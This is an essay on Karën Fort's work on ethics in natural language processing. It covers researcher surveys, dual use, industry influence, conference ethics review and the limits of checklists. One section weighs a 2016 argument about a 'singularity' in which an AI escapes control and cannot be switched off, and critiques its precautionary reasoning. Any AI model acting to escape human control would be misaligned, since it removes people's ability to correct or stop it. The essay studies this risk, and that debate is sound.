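| Does the public understand the tools' limits? | 4.9% yes | 7% yes |
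| Do the courses you teach on cover ethics? | 14.7% yes | 19% yes |

The French figure for responsibility may overstate the share of respondents who accepted some responsibility by up to ten points. It adds together three answers: that responsibility is definitely the respondent's own role (40.2 per cent), that the whole team shares it (34.3 per cent) and that it belongs to one member of the team (1 per cent). All the answers to the question add up to almost 110 per cent, so some people evidently ticked more than one.

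Differences in wording also explain part of the gap in refused projects. The French survey asked whether people had refused *or limited* a project, so more people could answer yes. Fort and Couillault suggest another explanation, that European funders require applicants to assess the ethics of their projects. In the international survey, 23 per cent of responses were recorded as "not applicable". Among those who answered yes or no, about 31 per cent had refused a project.

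Fort and Couillault meant their question about raising the alarm to refer to government whistleblowing procedures, but some of those who answered yes were thinking of misconduct by colleagues. The share who knew of an official procedure was therefore probably below 34 per cent.

Participation was voluntary, so people who care about ethics were more likely to respond. The paper calls the French sample representative because it was about half the size of the usual attendance at the main French conference, but sample size does not correct for this self-selection. The paper does acknowledge that its questions leaned towards greater concern for ethics.

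#### "Leave ethics to the users"

Some French respondents disagreed with the whole exercise. One wrote that ethical questions apply to the use of knowledge, not to science itself, so researchers should deal with the science. Another blamed France's decline on the precautionary principle and the country's protection of its culture. Fort found no such comments in the international survey.

In their 2016 text, Fort and her co-editors reply that scientists are citizens first. This shows that researchers may not opt out, but it gives them no more responsibility than anyone else. The editors give a better reply in their conclusion, where they say that the scientific community is best placed to assess the risks of its own work. The survey supports this, at least as researchers see it. Of the international respondents, 91 per cent think the public does not understand what the tools can and cannot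 do. If they are right, leaving ethics to users means leaving it to people who lack the necessary information.

#### Concern and action seven years later

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed the field again in 2022, this time about dual use. Of 256 people who began, only 48 finished, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. Seventy-seven per cent thought dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked about prevention, 31.8 per cent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7 per cent said they tried to choose tasks that others were unlikely to misuse.

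One participant wrote "Please don't ruin science", so the objection from 2015 persisted. The surveys can't show whether attitudes changed, because their questions differ and the later sample is so small. Both suggest that concern is much more common than action. In 2022 only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institution's support, which may partly explain the gap.

### What responsibility requires

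Fort does not attribute this gap to bad character. In a 2018 talk on ethics, she and Amblard listed, among other needs, the need to relieve researchers of guilt. This fits with her 2017 slides, where she sets out what institutions would have to change before researchers could be expected to make ethical choices.

Fort asks for real protection for researchers and whistleblowers, who in her view have no proper way to raise the alarm. They also cannot invoke professional secrecy, as doctors can, when they hold sensitive data. The risk is greater in companies. In Loria's profile, she recalls a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Two of its four authors lost their jobs on Google's ethics team.

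Governments can also put pressure on researchers. In 2025, Martin, Fort and Micoulaud-Franchi studied the lists of forbidden terms that the Trump administration was using to re-examine research grants. They analysed 64,434 articles with "mental health" in their titles and concluded that the subject would be impossible to study without the forbidden words. On a 2026 slide, Fort says that publishing on such subjects is forbidden in the United States. This overstates the policy, which their 2025 paper describes as working through funding reviews and retractions.

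#### Time and credit

Fort wants universities to count work on ethics when they assess researchers. Otherwise, researchers who study the possible misuse of a tool have less time for the publications that decide careers. She also wants them to set aside time for ethical reflection, and suggests in brackets that they might have to impose it.

Fort and Couillault blame the badly worded questions in their own survey on their hurry to meet two conference deadlines. They call time pressure one of the main causes of ethical problems in research, and perhaps the main one.

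#### Honest claims about performance

In talks since at least 2021, Fort has criticised the "overselling" of research results. In 2018 she and Amblard illustrated the problem with a news story about a robot in Britain that was taken out of service because it was ineffective. Exaggeration matters to dual use because officials act on what they believe a tool can do. Her co-edited text gives the example of IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* After that, removing names from court rulings seemed easy, and the French government was considering using software to do it.

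A more recent example is m2m100, a translation model whose developers said it covered 100 languages, including Breton. Fort shows its French translation of a Breton sentence about language being a world in which a person lives and struggles. The translation is about a man who "left the bedtime", a phrase that appears twice. This is only one sentence, but it shows that a model said to cover a language can still translate it poorly.

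Fort and three colleagues have begun to study such claims systematically. *COCOA*, by Bleuze, Ducel and colleagues (2026), is a corpus of sentences from NLP papers published between 1952 and 2024. The researchers labelled a sample by the role each sentence plays in the argument and trained a model to label the rest. An earlier French version of the study found that abstracts increasingly begin with background and end with results. This shows a change in how researchers present their work, but showing that they exaggerate more would require comparing the claims in each paper with its evidence.

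#### Industry influence

Fort lists conflicts of interest among the field's neglected problems, and cites as evidence a paper of which she is the last author. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) analysed 78,187 NLP publications and the CVs of 701 authors. Industry presence among authors was steady for years, then grew by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of the industry publications and also funded academics through grants and internships.

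These figures measure industry's presence, not whether companies changed anyone's conclusions, and some of the growth must reflect good research that only companies could afford. But a researcher who hopes for a grant or a job from a company has a reason not to criticise its products, and readers need to know about that connection. The paper's request for more transparency about industry's influence is therefore reasonable even without proof that companies have distorted research.

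### Advanced AI

If researchers are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their work, they may also have to consider whether AI could one day escape human control. Fort and colleagues discussed this question in 2016 when introducing Amblard's article. They use "singularity" to mean the point at which an AI can replace humanity and is autonomous, so that nobody can switch it off.

1. A grid of risks is no help here, because nobody can properly assess the risk of something that keeps changing.
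2. Either there will be a singularity or there will not.
3. If there will not, AI may still be dangerous, but people can control the danger. Research can continue while researchers assess each application.
4. If there will, the risk becomes infinite, because there is no way back.
5. In that case the precautionary principle would require restricting all research in that direction now.

The third step does not follow, because an AI system could do irreversible damage without becoming autonomous, for example by helping someone make a weapon. The absence of a singularity therefore does not guarantee control. The fourth step depends on equating "irreversible" with "infinite". If the possible loss were infinite, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else, and the argument would justify banning almost anything. A very large but finite loss would still justify precautions, but their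 extent would depend on how likely the loss is.

The three editors do not endorse a ban. They say that Amblard seems to doubt the singularity and that a 2016 Stanford study points the same way. Amblard is less dismissive than this suggests, writing that we are still far from a system able to think about itself, but also that the rapid spread of deep neural networks has made the question important again.

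In the cloning example, the editors approve of a field that waited until a technique was mature before restricting it. But if the danger is that nobody can go back, that could be too late.

#### Are AI's capacities exaggerated?

Fort's later remarks are more sceptical. In Loria's profile from late 2024, she says the real danger of AI comes less from its capacities, "which have to an extent been exaggerated", than from developers' neglect of ethics and the effects on society and the environment.

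As a general description of the technology's capacities, "exaggerated" is no longer accurate. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Companies may still oversell particular products, and the Breton example is a fair criticism of one. Fort has underestimated the pace of progress before. In July 2018, she and Amblard wrote that neural methods were far less impressive in NLP than in other fields, a few months before Google's BERT model transformed NLP.

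The claim about neglect does not depend on the one about capacities. Developers can neglect ethics whether their systems are weak or strong, and a model's skill at mathematics does not help underpaid annotators. But the contrast between the two claims no longer works, because neglect does more damage when the system is more powerful. Dual use is the clearest case, since a more capable tool is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

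Fort has not changed her emphasis. In her June 2026 Sciences Po slides, she put an article on how AI "could ultimately destroy us" under the label *chiffon rouge*, a red rag that distracts attention. She then turned to "the real issues (today)", including energy, water, the workers who filter violent content and the languages that models handle badly. She gives no argument in the slides for calling this fear a distraction. She also writes that nobody really knows how to evaluate large language models yet, which, if true, makes it hard to be confident that their dangers are small.

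## The limits of checklists and ethics review

Researchers who accept responsibility for their work still need a way to examine it. NLP researchers have tried charters, risk grids, checklists and ethics review at conferences. Fort has helped write or run several of these, but she warns audiences not to rely on them alone.

### Four ways to examine research

The Ethics and Big Data Charter, which Fort helped write, is a form for documenting a dataset. Alain Couillault's group drafted it in monthly meetings between June and December 2012 and revised it in 2015. The people who produce the data fill it in themselves. They state who did what, on what terms and for what pay, how they checked quality, and whether they obtained consent and removed identifying details. They also list the licences, including those of any older datasets included in the new one, and any special laws that apply. *Where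 the data are coming from?*, a paper Fort co-signed, presents the charter as a way to encourage traceability.

The risk grid by Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and colleagues is for assessing a system's effects once it is in use. An assessor applying it to their voice system for warehouse workers might consider a worker's autonomy under risks to the individual, and the effect on jobs under risks to society. In her 2023 slides, Fort calls this grid *complète*, though she later warns in the same talk about lists that only seem complete.

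The responsible NLP checklist mainly concerns what authors report. Its makers drew on three earlier lists, and authors had to complete it to appear at the NAACL conference in 2022, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. It covers the risks and limitations of the work, licences, personal information in the data, the amount of computing used, the use of AI assistants, and the recruitment, pay and consent of human participants. Authors now fill it in when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main ACL conferences. For each "yes", they must identify the section of the paper that contains the information.

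In all three cases the researchers can assess themselves. Ethics review brings in someone else, who reads the paper and judges it.

### How ethics review works

A paper's scientific reviewers and the editor in charge of it can flag it for ethics review, but they must give a reason. The ethics chairs then discard the many flags that don't need a full review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers are flagged without any reason given. Other reviewers flag a paper because it has no ethics section, which is optional. Human annotators, sensitive data or a medical application justify a flag only if the reviewer has a specific concern, such as exploitation.

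The chairs assign each remaining paper to an ethics reviewer, while other reviewers assess the equations and experiments. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a guide compiled partly from texts that Fort co-wrote, advises ethics reviewers to connect each problem to the ACL code of ethics and suggest a remedy. They should not apply their own country's laws to everyone. For example, a reviewer should not object that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, but can ask whether the annotators earned a living wage where they live. About 4 per cent of submissions get a full ethics review.

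The reviewer can find the paper acceptable, recommend accepting it on conditions, or recommend rejecting it on ethical grounds. The conference's chairs make the final decision. The table shows the three conferences where Fort co-chaired the ethics review, with figures from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
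|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |

The rows are not fully comparable. EMNLP's organisers brought in the ethics chairs only after the scientific reviewing, which may explain why so few papers reached them and why so many of those had serious problems. The NAACL figures in the last two columns are recommendations, which Fort and her co-chair Emily Bender made only for the 30 papers that were not already likely to be rejected. The programme chairs eventually accepted seven papers conditionally, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

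Flagging is probably the weakest part of the process, because ethics reviewers never see a paper that nobody flags. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), one committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. ACL has since published more guidance on flagging, though much of it aims to reduce unnecessary flags rather than catch the papers that reviewers miss.

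Better flagging would not remove another limit of ethics review. In its guide, ACL tells reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This is fair to authors, who can't be expected to meet a standard nobody has agreed on, but it means that a harmful practice can pass if enough researchers accept it. Fort says her colleagues no longer question microwork. If so, a reviewer who shared her view of microwork could ask how much the workers earned but could hardly object to the practice itself.

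### Why Fort distrusts lists

In a September 2021 talk, Fort wrote in a slide title that guidelines and checklists "are great, but won't fix this". In 2023, she wrote that people like them because they are simple and give an "illusion of completeness". Another version of the 2023 slides has a section called "the trap of good practices". These slides are about guidelines in general, not conference review.

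The point about completeness is partly logical, since people write a list in advance and can't include a harm that none of them thought of. The claim that lists make researchers overconfident is psychological, and her slides offer no evidence for it. Some lists also come with a warning. The introduction to ACL's *Ethics Review Questions* (2021), for example, describes the list as not exhaustive and encourages reviewers to note other concerns.

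For the rest of her argument, Fort quotes a 2020 paper by the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. He writes that breaking an ethics code has no consequences, that institutions use ethics mainly for marketing, and that reading ethics guidelines does not significantly influence software developers' decisions.

The claim about consequences is true of most voluntary codes but no longer quite true of NLP conferences. ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in March 2020, and the organisers of EMNLP 2020 reserved the right to reject papers that violated it. The sanction is still weak, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere and a company can sell a product without publishing anything.

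The claim about developers comes from an experiment that Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill published in 2018. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems, and told some of them to consider the ACM code. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from a control group's. ACL uses the ACM's code, so the result is uncomfortable for NLP. But this is one experiment with hypothetical cases, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. It also tested a code that people read once, whereas authors who fill in a conference checklist know that reviewers will see their answers. I expect that to matter more than reading a code does, though the experiment didn't test checklists.

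Fort doesn't conclude that researchers should throw the lists away. She gives three rules for using them:

1. Start thinking and discussing without the list.
2. Use the list as a supplement.
3. Do not stop thinking because you have checked everything on it.

The order matters, because someone who reads the list first may look only for the problems it names.

### A program that guesses sexual orientation

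Fort and three colleagues on ACL's ethics committee built a tutorial around this kind of discussion. *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing* (Benotti, Fort and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample exercise, the abstract of an invented paper adapted from a real one. The invented researchers train a program on more than 35,000 photographs of faces to tell gay people from heterosexual people. With one photograph, it is correct in 80 per cent of cases for men and 70 per cent for women. The researchers say their findings fit a theory about hormones before birth and reveal a threat to gay people's privacy and safety.

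These researchers could do quite well on a checklist without settling whether anyone should build the program. The abstract mentions a risk, so they can answer "yes" when asked whether they discuss risks. They can also say where they describe the data, the model and the results. Consent would be harder, but they could explain that the photographs were public.

The tutorial's questions are more open, such as who could benefit from the technology and who could be harmed. A government that punishes homosexuality has an obvious use for it, and it is hard to think of a benefit that would outweigh that harm. The researchers might reply that they are warning people about something others can already do. The group would then have to decide whether the warning required a working program and whether publishing the method makes the threat worse. A checklist can require authors to write about risk, but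 someone still has to judge whether what they write justifies the study.

The program's accuracy alone does not show how much harm its mistakes could do. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time for gay and heterosexual men alike, and 5 per cent of men are gay. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly label 40 of the 50 gay men but also label 190 of the 950 heterosexual men as gay. About five in six of the men it labelled gay would therefore be heterosexual. In a country where people are attacked for being gay, the program would endanger these heterosexual men as well as gay men.

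Participants also consider other explanations for the result. The program uses grooming as well as the shape of the nose, so it may partly detect how people choose to present themselves in photographs, which would be weak evidence about hormones.

A defender of checklists could add each of these points as an item, and the tutorial's questions are themselves a list. But nobody can answer "Who can be harmed?" with a tick. The example is therefore a good argument for open questions and discussion, but not against writing questions down.

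Discussion doesn't guarantee a firm decision either. ACL's guide contains a sample review of a system that would reveal people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code. Readers of the paper could still learn how to build such a system.

### Tutorials, fiction and factories

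The tutorial first ran in Dubrovnik in May 2023, with two groups of about ten people. Fort gave the opening lecture on ethical theories and the history of research ethics. Each group then criticised an abstract, looked at the other group's notes and presented its conclusions (Benotti, Fort and colleagues, 2023, in *EACL 2023*). The worksheet suggests roles for the members, including a devil's advocate, and has the groups plan the ethics section that the invented paper should have contained.

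A larger version, for about 60 participants, took place in Vienna in July 2025. *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) provides nine abstracts, including new ones on exaggerated claims about autism and on experiments with medical myths written by a language model. The organisers also wanted participants to practise deciding when to flag a paper, the part of conference review that most needs help.

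The organisers explain how to run the sessions, but we can't tell from this whether participants later wrote or reviewed papers differently. Hagendorff's objection to guidelines could apply to tutorials too. Tutorials also reach few people in a field where NAACL alone had almost 2,000 submissions in 2021.

Fort also has doctoral students write dystopian stories about technologies that have gone badly wrong. This work led to *Think before loading*, a 2024 book she produced with seven colleagues. A story can show a technology in ordinary life, which may make its effects easier to imagine than a table of risks would. But a vivid story can also make an unlikely harm seem likely, so fiction is better for finding questions than for answering them.

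Fort worked on "ethics by design" in AI-PROFICIENT, a European project on AI in factories. This approach means dealing with ethical problems while engineers are still designing a system. Loria's list of her publications includes several papers on this with Marc Anderson, one of them a 2024 article evaluating how acceptable their ethical recommendations were. Acceptability is worth measuring because someone who joins a project early can still change the design, unlike a conference reviewer, but only if the engineers take their advice.

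### The case for clear rules

Many researchers want more guidance. ACL's ethics committee surveyed the society's members in early 2022, and Benotti and colleagues report what respondents considered the committee's most urgent tasks. Half of respondents mentioned more resources and discussion forums to raise awareness and clarify ethics review policies, 36 per cent mentioned training materials for authors and reviewers, and 26 per cent wanted more outreach.

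Benotti and colleagues take this to mean that a majority wanted clear guidelines. The figures don't quite show that, because the 50 per cent combines people who wanted clearer policies with people who wanted places to talk. The survey is at least as much evidence for the tutorials as for rules. As with Fort's 2015 surveys, people who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply.

A stronger argument for lists is that they give everyone the same minimum expectations. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?*, propose a checklist for the responsible use of data, one of the three lists behind the responsible NLP checklist. They note that researchers disagree about when they need ethics review, and that university review boards differ in expertise and in what they examine. In slides about the conference reviews, Bender (2024) notes that people affected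 by NLP often fall outside the university boards' definition of a "human subject".

Without such expectations, authors leave out a great deal. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, a 2023 paper on research with crowdworkers, summarises earlier counts showing that about 10 per cent of papers at three major NLP conferences used crowdsourcing, and that only 17 per cent of those mentioned payment. A simple question can correct this sort of omission. A checklist will not make anyone pay annotators fairly, but it makes the subject harder to avoid. Underpaid annotators were the reason Fort began writing about ethics.

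In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) manually classified all the ethics sections from ACL 2021 by whether they covered the benefits of the research, its potential harms and the vulnerable groups affected. Such a classification can show which subjects authors neglect, but not whether writing the section led them to change their research.

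### Chairing reviews while criticising lists

Fort's criticism conflicts less with her work for ACL than it might seem to. She argues that lists are insufficient, not useless, and the ACL Ethics Committee, which she co-chaired, took the same view. In the committee's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), the co-chairs explain that their guidelines for authors avoid a checklist because authors could follow one blindly and still miss ethical problems. The committee also chose to advise conferences and let them run their own reviews.

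ACL as a whole is less consistent. The committee contributed to the responsible NLP checklist, and ACL's guide describes that checklist shortly before a passage in which ACL refuses to give authors an ethics checklist. The two positions are compatible if the existing checklist is about reporting and an ethics checklist would be about whether the research is ethical. An author in a hurry may miss this distinction, especially because the existing checklist has "responsible" in its name.

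Punishment is a more difficult subject for Fort. She quotes Hagendorff's complaint that breaking a code has no consequences, and in her 2017 slides she wanted to impose the charter on all research funding agencies. But she and Bender, in their report on the reviews for NAACL (2021), call a punitive process "counter-productive". They say it makes no sense to divide papers into wholly ethical and wholly unethical ones, and that no process could catch every problem. They had all the seriously flagged papers reviewed, even those likely to be rejected for other reasons, so that their authors would get advice.

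Conditional acceptance is a reasonable compromise because authors can correct the problem but lose their place at the conference if they don't. Rejection is still necessary for the worst cases. In interviews for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), organisers and reviewers of computer security conferences also described rejection as an essential last resort, but one that teaches little to anyone except the authors.

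Some problems cannot be corrected by the time a paper reaches a conference. Fort and Bender give the example of data that researchers collected by violating people's privacy. An ethics section cannot repair this, and reviewers can only refuse to publish the results. A funding agency that required the charter before paying for the data could have stopped the project if somebody had checked the answers.
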